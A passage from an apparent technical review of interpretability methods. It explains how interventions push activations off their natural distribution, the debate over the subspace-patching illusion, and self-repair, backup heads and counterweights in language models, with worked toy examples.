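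Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. As a baseline, they swapped each altered activation for the natural one it was supposed to imitate and measured again. For all three methods, the altered activations lay further from the natural ones than this baseline did. They also used measures such as the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to its neighbours.

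Grant and colleagues stress that these results show only that off-distribution activity is common, and don't invalidate the methods. But the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the activations before any feature was removed, so a knock-out that substitutes a reconstruction with one feature missing makes two changes at once. Subtracting the feature from the original activation avoids the change caused by reconstruction.

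### Harmless and harmful departures

Some departures don't affect the output because later computation cancels them. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2), adding (1, 1) to the input adds 1 − 1 = 0 to the first output and 2 − 2 = 0 to the second. The vector (1, 1) lies in the matrix's null-space, the set of changes that the matrix turns into zero. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to everything that follows a layer. If f is the rest of the network and X is a set of activations, the behavioural null-space contains every change v for which f(x + v) = f(x) for all x in X. Such a change can be large and still harmless to a claim about the output. But it can undermine a claim about the steps in between, because the individual products in the example change even though their sums don't.

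A change can also activate a dormant pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs but can influence the output when something switches it on. (Grant and colleagues call these hidden pathways.) They construct a small network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than 0. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which scores 0.25 through u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which scores 0.5 through u₂. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score 0. The unit u₃ outputs 0 on all four.

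Mean-difference patching from B to A adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This turns the first B activation into (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5 entirely through u₃. The second becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and scores 0.25 through u₁. Both patches succeed, but one works through a unit that no natural input uses, and you can't tell which from the score.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. This makes the effect disappear, which they take as confirmation that the dormant unit caused it. In this network, the nearest such average is the class A mean, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0 even though both natural members of the class score above 0. The second B activation moves to the same point and also loses its effect, although it never used u₃, so the check doesn't isolate the dormant unit. This example also shows that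 an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, which is a risk for mean ablation.

Off-distribution activity can also cause unwanted behavior on prompts that the experimenter never tried. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal c and a third class, C. After the patch that works through u₃, the network outputs A when c is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On natural activations, it outputs C only when c exceeds 1.25. If every test prompt has c below 0.75, the patch appears to have no side effects. Ruling out such changes would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible.

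Whether any of this is harmful depends on the claim. In slides on the work, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found "a computational pathway" for a behavior and claiming to have found "the" pathway. A dormant pathway supports only the first claim. Similarly, if accuracy remains high after a knock-out, the result is useful to an engineer who wants to prune the removed part, even if the resulting state is unnatural. But a researcher who claims that the network relies on a backup in ordinary operation needs to know whether the backup ever works on ordinary inputs.

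### Training an intervention to stay close to natural activity

Grant and colleagues propose reducing the problem by adding a term called the counterfactual latent loss to the DAS training objective. For each intervention, they average natural activations from inputs that already have the values the intervention is supposed to produce. The loss penalises the altered activation for differing from this average in position or direction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this term reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the interventions' success rate.

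They also tested a version that applies the penalty only within the subspaces that DAS assigns to the variables. On synthetic data with ten classes, two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise, training with this penalty alone gave a distance of 0.007 along the meaningful coordinates, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS. The success rates were nearly the same, at 99.9% and 99.7%. The penalty did better than ordinary DAS when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing. Over 30 training runs, differences in distance accounted for 73% of the variance in success on the new classes. But those runs mixed three training objectives, so part of the correlation may reflect other differences between the objectives.

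The loss pulls activations back even when their departure is harmless, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that there are no dormant pathways. Its target is also an average, so it has the weakness just described. Knock-outs also make the target harder to obtain. A researcher who changes a subject from singular to plural can collect natural activations for plural subjects, but deleting grammatical number would require natural activations for a subject with no number.

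### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a dormant pathway can make a direction seem to represent a concept. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), then multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal.

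Suppose the current input is 1, and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the correct output for an input of 5 without changing the third unit. The disconnected unit supplies the information about the new input, and the dormant unit carries it to the output.

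A projection knock-out along the same direction is equally misleading. With x = 5, it turns (5, 0, 5) into (2.5, −2.5, 5), and the output falls to −5 + 5 = 0, so a direction that plays no part in the normal computation looks indispensable. Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 XL, using the formula x − (v·x)v, where v need not have unit length. They chose v to imitate a method for editing facts in a model. When they removed the part of v that has no effect on later computation, the intervention barely made the new fact more likely.

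Their main experiment used GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which position holds the repeated name, and that heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's 3,072 neurons and another in the residual stream, then patched between prompts with the names in opposite positions. They measured what percentage of the margin the patch removed, so a value above 100% means that the model scored the wrong name higher on average.

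| Site | Whole activation | Learned direction | Learned direction without its ignored part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 dimensions of neuron activity to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the part of it that lies in these dimensions, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, where the corresponding part is whatever the three main name-copying heads can't read, all three patches had a large effect. Makelov and colleagues also found an MLP direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain nothing the model learned about names, so a successful patch along a learned direction doesn't by itself show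 that the layer performs the task.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Natural activations usually vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully captures a concept will often have an ignored part. They regard this as a fact about geometry and say a confirmed dormant pathway would be an interesting discovery about the network.

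They also argue that the check for the illusion fails on the toy network. The direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the remainder raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full increase, so the check rejects the unit that carries the signal.

That figure depends on the remainder's length, which is less than 1. If we rescale the remainder to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the output reaches 5, the full effect. (Wu and colleagues state that rescaling makes the result worse, but the arithmetic shows that it improves the result.) The check still can't separate the two candidates, because the illusory direction's remainder also points along (0, 2, 1) and has the full effect once rescaled. This happens because a network with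 a single output depends on only one direction of its hidden layer. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the toy labels artificial, since rotating the hidden coordinates lets the illusory direction take the third unit's role. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so the experiment there doesn't have the single-output problem.

On GPT-2, Wu and colleagues object to scoring the patch by the fraction of the model's margin it removes, because a tiny margin can halve without any change in behaviour. The patch along the MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of prompts, which they read as a failure to find any structure. But the average margin was about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, and removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of about 6 to 1. That is a substantial shift for one direction in one layer, even if it rarely flips the answer. Their objection to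 a further experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may simply have produced a direction that returns the other answer.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues reproduced the low rate of changed answers and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The groups disagree about whether an explanation of the network should include a pathway that only an intervention activates. If a knock-out is meant to reveal how the network normally works, the explanation should leave that pathway out.

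In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why learned directions often have this problem. They prove that when the changes are small, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the input changes an activation by (1, 0), but the output responds only to the second coordinate. Patching the whole activation has no effect, while patching along the diagonal between the two coordinate axes has an effect of 0.5.

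Standard DAS training rewards larger effects, so it favours such directions. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, changing the last state before the output along a direction learned from movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input. By their standard, the residual-stream direction's higher figure (140.7% against 123.6%) isn't evidence that it isolates name position more cleanly.

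### How a knock-out can invent a backup

Both problems can imitate redundancy. In the toy network with x = 5 and hidden values (5, 0, 5), suppose an experimenter projects out the direction (0, −1, 2)/√5, from which a probe could read x perfectly. The removal leaves (5, 2, 1), and the output is still 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second unit contributed nothing before and now contributes 4 of the 5. If the experimenter also resets that unit to 0, the output drops to 1. Neither removal changes the output alone, but together they lower it by 4, so the interaction is +4, the usual sign of a backup. Here, though, the projection itself set the second unit to 2, without any response from the network. That unit is 0 on every natural input.

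A dormant pathway in a later layer can have the same effect. Suppose a component's activity, a, lies between 4 and 6 on every natural input and adds directly to the margin, and the margin averages 5. A later unit adds 1.5 × max(0, 2 − a). Zeroing the component makes this unit contribute 3, so the margin falls only to 3. Removing the later unit alone changes nothing, and removing both lowers the margin to 0, so the interaction is 5 − 2 − 0 = +3. Here the network does respond, as in genuine self-repair, but only to a value of a that never occurs naturally.

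### Checks to run

The most direct check compares the altered activations with natural variation. The experimenter saves natural activations from the same layer and token position, sets some aside, and measures how far these lie from the rest. The altered activations should lie no further from the rest than the set-aside ones do. However, a single overall distance can miss unnatural changes. If natural activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 768 dimensions, two of them are typically about 39.2 apart. Moving one of them by 5 along a direction in which natural activations never vary raises the distance only to about 39.5.

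Grant and colleagues suggest a more sensitive procedure. The experimenter finds the altered activation's nearest natural neighbours, fits a flat surface to them, and projects the altered activation onto it. The experimenter then adds the leftover, which is the part that natural variation doesn't explain, to a varied set of natural activations and checks whether the output changes. In the toy network, the natural activations form the line (t, 0, t), and the point on it nearest to (5, 2, 1) is (3, 0, 3). The leftover, (2, 2, −2), raises the output by 2 × 2 − 2 = 2, so the apparent backup fails the check. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a pass covers only the activations the experimenter tried.

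The next check repeats the knock-out with a milder replacement. In the example with the later unit, setting a to 4, its lowest natural value, reduces the average margin to 4 and leaves the supposed backup inactive. The backup becomes active only when a drops below 2. Before dismissing it, the experimenter should search a broad range of text for inputs where a naturally falls that low, because a real backup would operate there. Milder removal doesn't expose the projection artefact in the output, since removing half of the direction gives (5, 1, 3) and the output is still 5. The artefact shows in the second unit's activity, which is already outside its natural range.

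For a learned direction, it also helps to patch the whole component and compare the effects, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. This comparison exposed the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2, where patching the direction had an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole MLP had an effect of −8%. But patching a whole component can also create a mixed state. In Pythia-410m, replacing the activations at only the adjective and verb positions of a movie review moved the answer about 20% further than replacing them across the entire review.

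## Measuring how the rest of the network responds: self-repair

If a knock-out passes these checks but the score barely changes, the experimenter can compare how much the part was adding to the score with how much the score fell to find out whether the later layers compensated.

### Direct and total effects

A component can affect the logits directly, through what it writes to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read the stream. The total effect of removing a component is the change in the output when all later components are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter holds every other component at its value from the intact run.

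McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, take these definitions from causal inference and show that the direct effect is easy to compute. The experimenter multiplies the component's output by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final stream into logits, and reuses the normalisation factor from the intact run. Only activity at the last token position can have a direct effect, because activity at earlier positions must pass through an attention head to reach the answer.

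Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token. Removing it changes the direct effect by −2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.5. Self-repair is then −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. If the logit had fallen by the full 2.0, self-repair would be 0. If it had fallen by 3.0, self-repair would be −1.0, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage, because later components that depended on the head now do worse. Self-repair is a net measure, so it can be 0 even when removing a head both activates a backup and breaks something else.

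The 1.5 can also come about in two quite different ways:

| | Head, intact | Later component, intact | Sum | Later component after the removal | Sum | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterweight | 2.0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the head contributed 2.0, and removing it makes it look only a quarter as important as it was. In the second row, the later component was already cancelling most of the head's output before the removal, so the head's net contribution was 0.5 and the removal measured it correctly. Much of the disagreement about self-repair is over which row describes real networks.

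### The backup heads in GPT-2 small

The sentences about Mary and John belong to a task called indirect-object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to reverse-engineer a behaviour of GPT-2 small. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name higher than the other 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

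Wang and colleagues first looked for heads with a direct effect on the margin. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output with its value from another prompt, but only along chosen routes. Here, they chose the routes to the logits that bypass all other heads. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 raised the margin. These are the name-copying heads described earlier, which they called name movers. Two more heads, the negative name movers, also attend to names (they draw information from the names' positions) but lower the names' logits.

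Wang and colleagues then knocked out all three name movers at once. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. The margin fell by only 5%, compared with the loss of about 11% that Gong and colleagues measured. When Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the damaged network, they found heads that now had a direct effect, and they called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

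Before the knock-out, four of the backup heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. "Backup" therefore describes only how these heads respond to a removal.

The backups also exposed a weakness in how researchers test circuits. A small circuit without backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the complete circuit of 26 heads fell 0.46 short. The small circuit's gaps became obvious only when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, because the model could then use other heads that the circuit lacked. Even the complete circuit failed a harder version of this test, which searched for the sets of heads whose removal produced the largest difference between the circuit and the model. The difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the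 original margin, so the 26 heads leave out much of what the model can use when damaged.

### Larger models and ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model based on DeepMind's Chinchilla design. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they removed one whole attention layer by substituting values from 15 other prompts, and measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the removal. In their main example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

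They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the most likely token, and that they lower it less when an attention layer promoting that token is missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Direct effect and compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. By that layer, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the logit.

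Both of these experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also happens on ordinary text. They removed single heads from Pythia-1B by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They did this on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training data, and repeated the measurement in several other models. Removing many of the later heads lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect, so self-repair also occurs outside a few specific tasks. It was usually incomplete, though, and varied greatly from token to token. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, the direct effect was sometimes large but had no clear relation to the damage from removing the head.

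Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They were less worried about its consequences for circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. Borderline components are easier to misjudge, especially because the amount of repair differs between them.

Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair, even though no later head or MLP can compensate for them. The MLP in the same layer can't compensate either, because this model runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel. Only the normalisation step can respond.

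### Normalisation

Before the unembedding, the network divides the final stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. If a removal shortens the stream, the network divides by a smaller number, so the remaining components end up larger.

Suppose the stream has length 10 and consists of a head's output, with length 6, and everything else, with length 8, at right angles to each other (6² + 8² = 10²). Removing the head leaves a vector of length 8, so the normalisation scales the rest up by 10/8 = 1.25. If the head contributed 2 to a logit of 6 and everything else contributed 4, the rest now contributes 5. The logit falls by 1, and self-repair is 1, although no head or neuron has responded. In general, with S and S′ as the normalisation factors before and after the removal, and with no later head or MLP responding,

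change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the direct effect.

In the example this is 0.25 × 6 − 1.25 × 2 = −1. If everything else had contributed 10, that contribution would have grown to 12.5, and the logit would have risen from 12 to 12.5 even though a helpful head was removed. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises in Pythia-160M when they zeroed a head in the last layer. Using the margin between two logits doesn't avoid the problem, since the same factor multiplies both. But a positive factor can't change which of the two is larger, so normalisation alone can't restore an answer that the removal has reversed.

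Rushing and Nanda examined another last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, on 99% with its mean, and on all of them with zero. They estimate that, across models, normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They consider this estimate rough because the percentages for individual tokens were so extreme that they had to cap them at 0 and 100%. Their remedy is either to avoid zero ablation or to freeze the normalisation factor at its value in the intact model. If the repair disappears when the factor is frozen, no other component compensated for the head.

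### Erasure neurons and copy suppression

Many later components lower a logit because an earlier one has raised it. When the earlier component is removed, they lower the logit less, which shows up as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this lowering "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure".

Rushing and Nanda traced this compensation to individual neurons. They removed a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, took the 2% of tokens on which that MLP layer compensated most, and found the neuron responsible for the largest share on each. This neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the removal. A few neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

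The neurons that compensate most vary from token to token, though. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. These figures also describe neurons selected for compensating most. Rushing and Nanda suspect that roughly 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly, in both directions, so the top few can add up to more than the layer's net compensation.

Attention heads can do something similar. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 in GPT-2 small (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), one of the two negative name movers. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the token's logit. In the sentence about the store, the name movers promote "Mary", which is in the prompt, so L10H7 lowers its logit. Without the name movers, L10H7 no longer has that prediction to suppress,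 so it stops lowering the logit, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this mechanism.

The two kinds of response can occur together. In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another. As the heads were removed, copy suppression fell almost to zero and the backup heads' contribution grew. A second experiment left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The suppressing heads then suppressed less, as expected if they oppose what the retrieval heads write, but the backup heads' contribution stayed level or fell slightly. Losing that direct input can therefore explain the suppressing heads' response but not the backup heads', which must depend on some other effect of the removal,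 perhaps a change in components in between.

### The case for a single explanation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in October 2026 that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their view, the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the removed signal in the intact network, and removing the signal releases that opposition.

The argument rests on the dose scale introduced earlier, on which a dose λ of 1 leaves a neuron's signal intact, 0 neutralises it and −1 reverses it. Ahmad and colleagues set the dose of the "core", the neurons that carry most of a model's verdict on whether a statement is true. They then take one later direction, replace its activation with the value it has on the partner prompt under the same treatment, and record how far the margin drops. This drop, E(λ), is the later direction's contribution. It is positive if the direction supports the right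 verdict and negative if it opposes it. They claim that for doses between −1 and 1,

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the contribution when the core's signal is neutral, and γ is the change in contribution per unit of dose. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a counterweight if γ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

One neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it has a fitted own of about −0.20 and γ of about −0.65. Its contribution is −0.20 − 0.65 = −0.85 in the intact model, −0.20 at dose 0, and +0.45 at dose −1. Neutralising the core (dose 0) therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.65, but on the fitted line the neuron still pushes against the right verdict, only less than before. An experimenter who sees the rise may mistake it for the neuron starting to support the right verdict.

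Ahmad and colleagues tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 478 to 598 pairs of statements per model. In each model, the core was one or two neurons, and reversing its signal removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. They chose the later directions from the weights alone, keeping those that most strongly promote or suppress a word related to truth or falsity. Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. They fitted each line at doses 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance at these new doses. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and no longer follow the line.

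The figure of 68 out of 81 only counts slopes that differ from zero, so it would include a direction with a steadily rising curve as well as one with a straight line. The predictions at ½ and −½ are a better test of shape, but those doses lie between the fitted ones. Ahmad and colleagues report that joining the neighbouring measurements predicts the responses at those doses with about a quarter of the line's squared error (weighted by measurement precision), and that a parabola does better still. The responses are therefore smooth and close to straight, with a slight but measurable curve.

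Ahmad and colleagues audited three counterweights, one in each of three models, and found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in them. Two of the three also went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, on both true and false statements, at a dose of −1 or slightly beyond, and the third did so at larger doses. Rescaling cannot change a sign. These results are compatible with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found, because deleting a signal tends to shorten the stream, whereas reversing it puts something of similar size in its place and need not shorten the stream. Ahmad and colleagues say that studies using deletion should still control for normalisation.

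### Does a negative slope mean opposition?

All of this evidence comes from one true/false task read at a single token, so Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The core was two of the three main name movers, and ten heads from the published work lay in later layers. Seven of the ten had a reliable slope and a nearly linear response, and all seven slopes were negative. These seven were the copy-suppression head L10H7, five backup name movers, and L10H0, the third main name mover. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope at −0.89, followed by a backup name mover at −0.13.

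From this, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was active all along. L10H0 doesn't fit well with the idea that the coupling is opposition, because it promotes the right name in the intact model. Its negative slope means only that it promotes the name more when the other two name movers weaken. A direction in Mistral shows the same pattern, with own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083. It contributes 0.219 to the right verdict in the intact model and 0.302 at dose 0. Backups and counterweights can both have negative slopes, so to tell them apart we also need the sign of the contribution at dose 1, in the intact model.

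The results are stronger evidence for the other half of the claim, that the response doesn't require a removal. A straight line implies that even a slight weakening of the core produces a proportionate response, and that the network would make the same adjustment on ordinary prompts where the core's signal is weak.

The negative name mover L11H10 was one of the three heads that failed the test. Its contribution first fell and then rose as the dose increased. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that L10H7 was absorbing most of the signal before it reached L11H10. When they set L10H7's dose along with the core's, the response of L11H10 became nearly linear and its slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27. Counterweights therefore respond to one another, and the slope measured for one depends on whether the others are free to respond.

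### Dormant backups and straight lines

Gong and colleagues instead describe self-repair in terms of dormant backups that matter only once the main component is gone. A single circuit therefore can't explain the model. A full explanation would also include which parts take over after a disruption.

The two accounts can both fit the same direction. If own = −γ, a direction's contribution at dose 1 is own + γ = 0. Removing it from the intact network has no effect, so it looks dormant, yet its contribution rises linearly as the core weakens. One attention direction in Llama comes close to this case and fits both accounts, with own at 0.002 and γ at −0.002, though its effect is very small even at full reversal.

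They disagree about a component that stays at zero until the main signal has fallen past some threshold. Compare a direction on the line 0.4 − 0.4λ with one that contributes nothing until the dose falls below 0.5 and then rises twice as fast:

| Dose λ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

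A knock-out at dose 0 gives 0.4 in both cases. The cases differ only at intermediate doses, which is a good reason to weaken a component in steps as well as remove it.

The directions that Ahmad and colleagues measured look more like the first row, but they acknowledge that their results don't rule out components of the second kind. Their selection could have missed some, because a backup whose output has no obvious link to words about truth would not have been among the 81. Averaging could also have hidden some, because the tests at ½ and −½ compare each line with an average over hundreds of statements. Suppose a direction switches on abruptly on every prompt, from 0 to 0.4, but at a different dose each time, with the thresholds spread evenly between 1 and 0. At dose λ it has switched on for a fraction 1 − λ of the prompts, so its average contribution is 0.4 × (1 − λ), which is exactly the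 straight line in the table. To rule out thresholds, the experimenter has to plot the response for each prompt separately.

### Why training might produce self-repair

It is not obvious why a network would learn to compensate for damage that doesn't occur in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, a training technique that switches off random activations so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Dropout may encourage backups in models that use it, but it can't be the general cause, because McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation in a model trained without any form of it. They conjecture instead that training updates may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such breakages. Nobody has shown that this happens often enough to matter.

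Counterweights can be useful when nothing is broken, so they don't need an explanation of this kind. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 improves GPT-2 small's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, by restraining predictions that copy an earlier word. Wang and colleagues had already proposed that negative name movers limit the loss from confident mistakes. On this view, self-repair is a by-product of restraint that operates all the time. Ahmad and colleagues found the main counterweights in the base versions of their four models, before any instruction tuning, so next-token training is enough to create them.

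Backup heads are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues doubt that training would keep perfect duplicates, but note that heads that do different jobs across all text can do the same job on one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda propose a more specific idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each improve a running estimate of the next token. Several heads may then share a job, such as copying a name. The first to act cancels the signal that triggers the job, so the later ones stay inactive. If an experimenter removes the first head, the signal persists and a later head responds.

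Some of their evidence fits this well. When they gave the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. The backups also copy names on some ordinary text without any intervention, which shows that their ability to move names isn't an artefact of off-distribution activity caused by the knock-out. Rushing and Nanda also found heads that contribute less when their own output is added back into their input, as they should if that output cancels the signal.

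Other evidence doesn't fit the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that the heads that attend to the previous token, and the induction heads that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups. The heads that steer the name movers away from a name work as a fixed step in a longer chain and are hard to describe as refining a guess. The hypothesis may hold for jobs that several layers can do equally well, but many heads don't have such jobs.

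## Finding the backup components

Measuring self-repair shows how much the network compensated for a removal, but not which components compensated. Wang and colleagues could identify the backup name movers by their direct effect on the margin because they knew which two names to compare. A more general procedure is to remove the known components (the primary set), then remove each of the others in turn and compare the damage with that caused by the same removal in the intact network.

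### Why it takes two measurements

Consider a network with four parts, each equal to 1 when active and 0 when removed, and the output

y = 2[p + (1 − p)b] + 3c.

The primary, p, adds 2 to the output, y. While p is active, the factor 1 − p is 0 and blocks the backup, b. Removing p lets b add the 2 instead. Part c always adds 3, and the last part, n, is active but has no effect on y. So y is 5 both with every part in place and with p removed.

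| Part | Cost of removal, p present | Cost of removal, p gone | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup b | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Irrelevant part n | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always-needed part c | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the intact network, b looks the same as n. Once p is removed, b matters, but c still matters more, even though c plays no part in the compensation. Only the growth in b's importance when p is removed distinguishes b from the other components.

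Gong and colleagues use a network like this one to prove, as mentioned earlier, that measurements on the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. Parts b and n are both active at 1, and removing either one doesn't change the output. The gradient of the output with respect to b is 2(1 − p), which is 0 while p is active, and the gradient with respect to n is always 0. Any score that depends only on a part's own activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact network therefore gives b and n the same value.

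The proof requires only one such network, so it doesn't show how common perfect dormancy is. The backups in GPT-2 small are not perfectly dormant. Removing all eight from the intact network lowers the margin by 0.30, about as much as removing the three main name movers.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues call their version of the procedure conditional co-ablation. For a primary set S and a candidate u, the score is

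score(u) = E(effect of removing u when S is gone) − E(effect of removing u when S is present).

Each effect is a list of changes, one for the logit of every possible next token. E measures the size of the effect as the variance of these changes across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and then averaged over prompts. Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a removal raises only the first logit by 1. The weighted mean change is 0.9, so E is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. If the removal raises both logits by 1, E is 0, as it should be, because the model's predictions stay the same.

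This measure doesn't require a correct answer, so experimenters can use it without knowing which tokens to compare. But it squares the changes, so it can't distinguish a component that helps from one that harms. If the effect of removing a component flips from −2 to +2 when the primary set is removed, its size doesn't change, so the score is 0. A counterweight usually gets a negative score because its effect shrinks once the primary set is gone. The method therefore misses counterweights, even when they account for much of the self-repair.

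### Interactions of all orders

With a single primary p, the pairwise interaction I(p, u) is the amount by which the damage from removing u grows when p is already gone. Removing u after p adds damage of Δ({p, u}) − Δ({p}), and subtracting Δ({u}), the damage from removing u alone, gives I(p, u).

For a larger primary set S, Gong and colleagues use the fact that the joint damage from removing any set of parts equals the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, counting a single part's own effect as a first-order interaction. They calculate how much more damage results from removing S and u together than from removing S alone. Every interaction that doesn't involve u cancels, leaving u's own effect plus its interactions with every group of primaries. With three primaries, these interactions comprise three pair terms, three triple terms and one quadruple term. The subtraction gives their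 sum plus u's own effect without computing each term separately.

Higher-order interactions matter when the primary components can replace one another. In the three-copy OR network described earlier, pairwise interactions don't reveal the redundancy. But if two of the copies form the primary set, removing both makes the third necessary, so its growth is 1. The sum can also hide interactions, since those of opposite sign may cancel.

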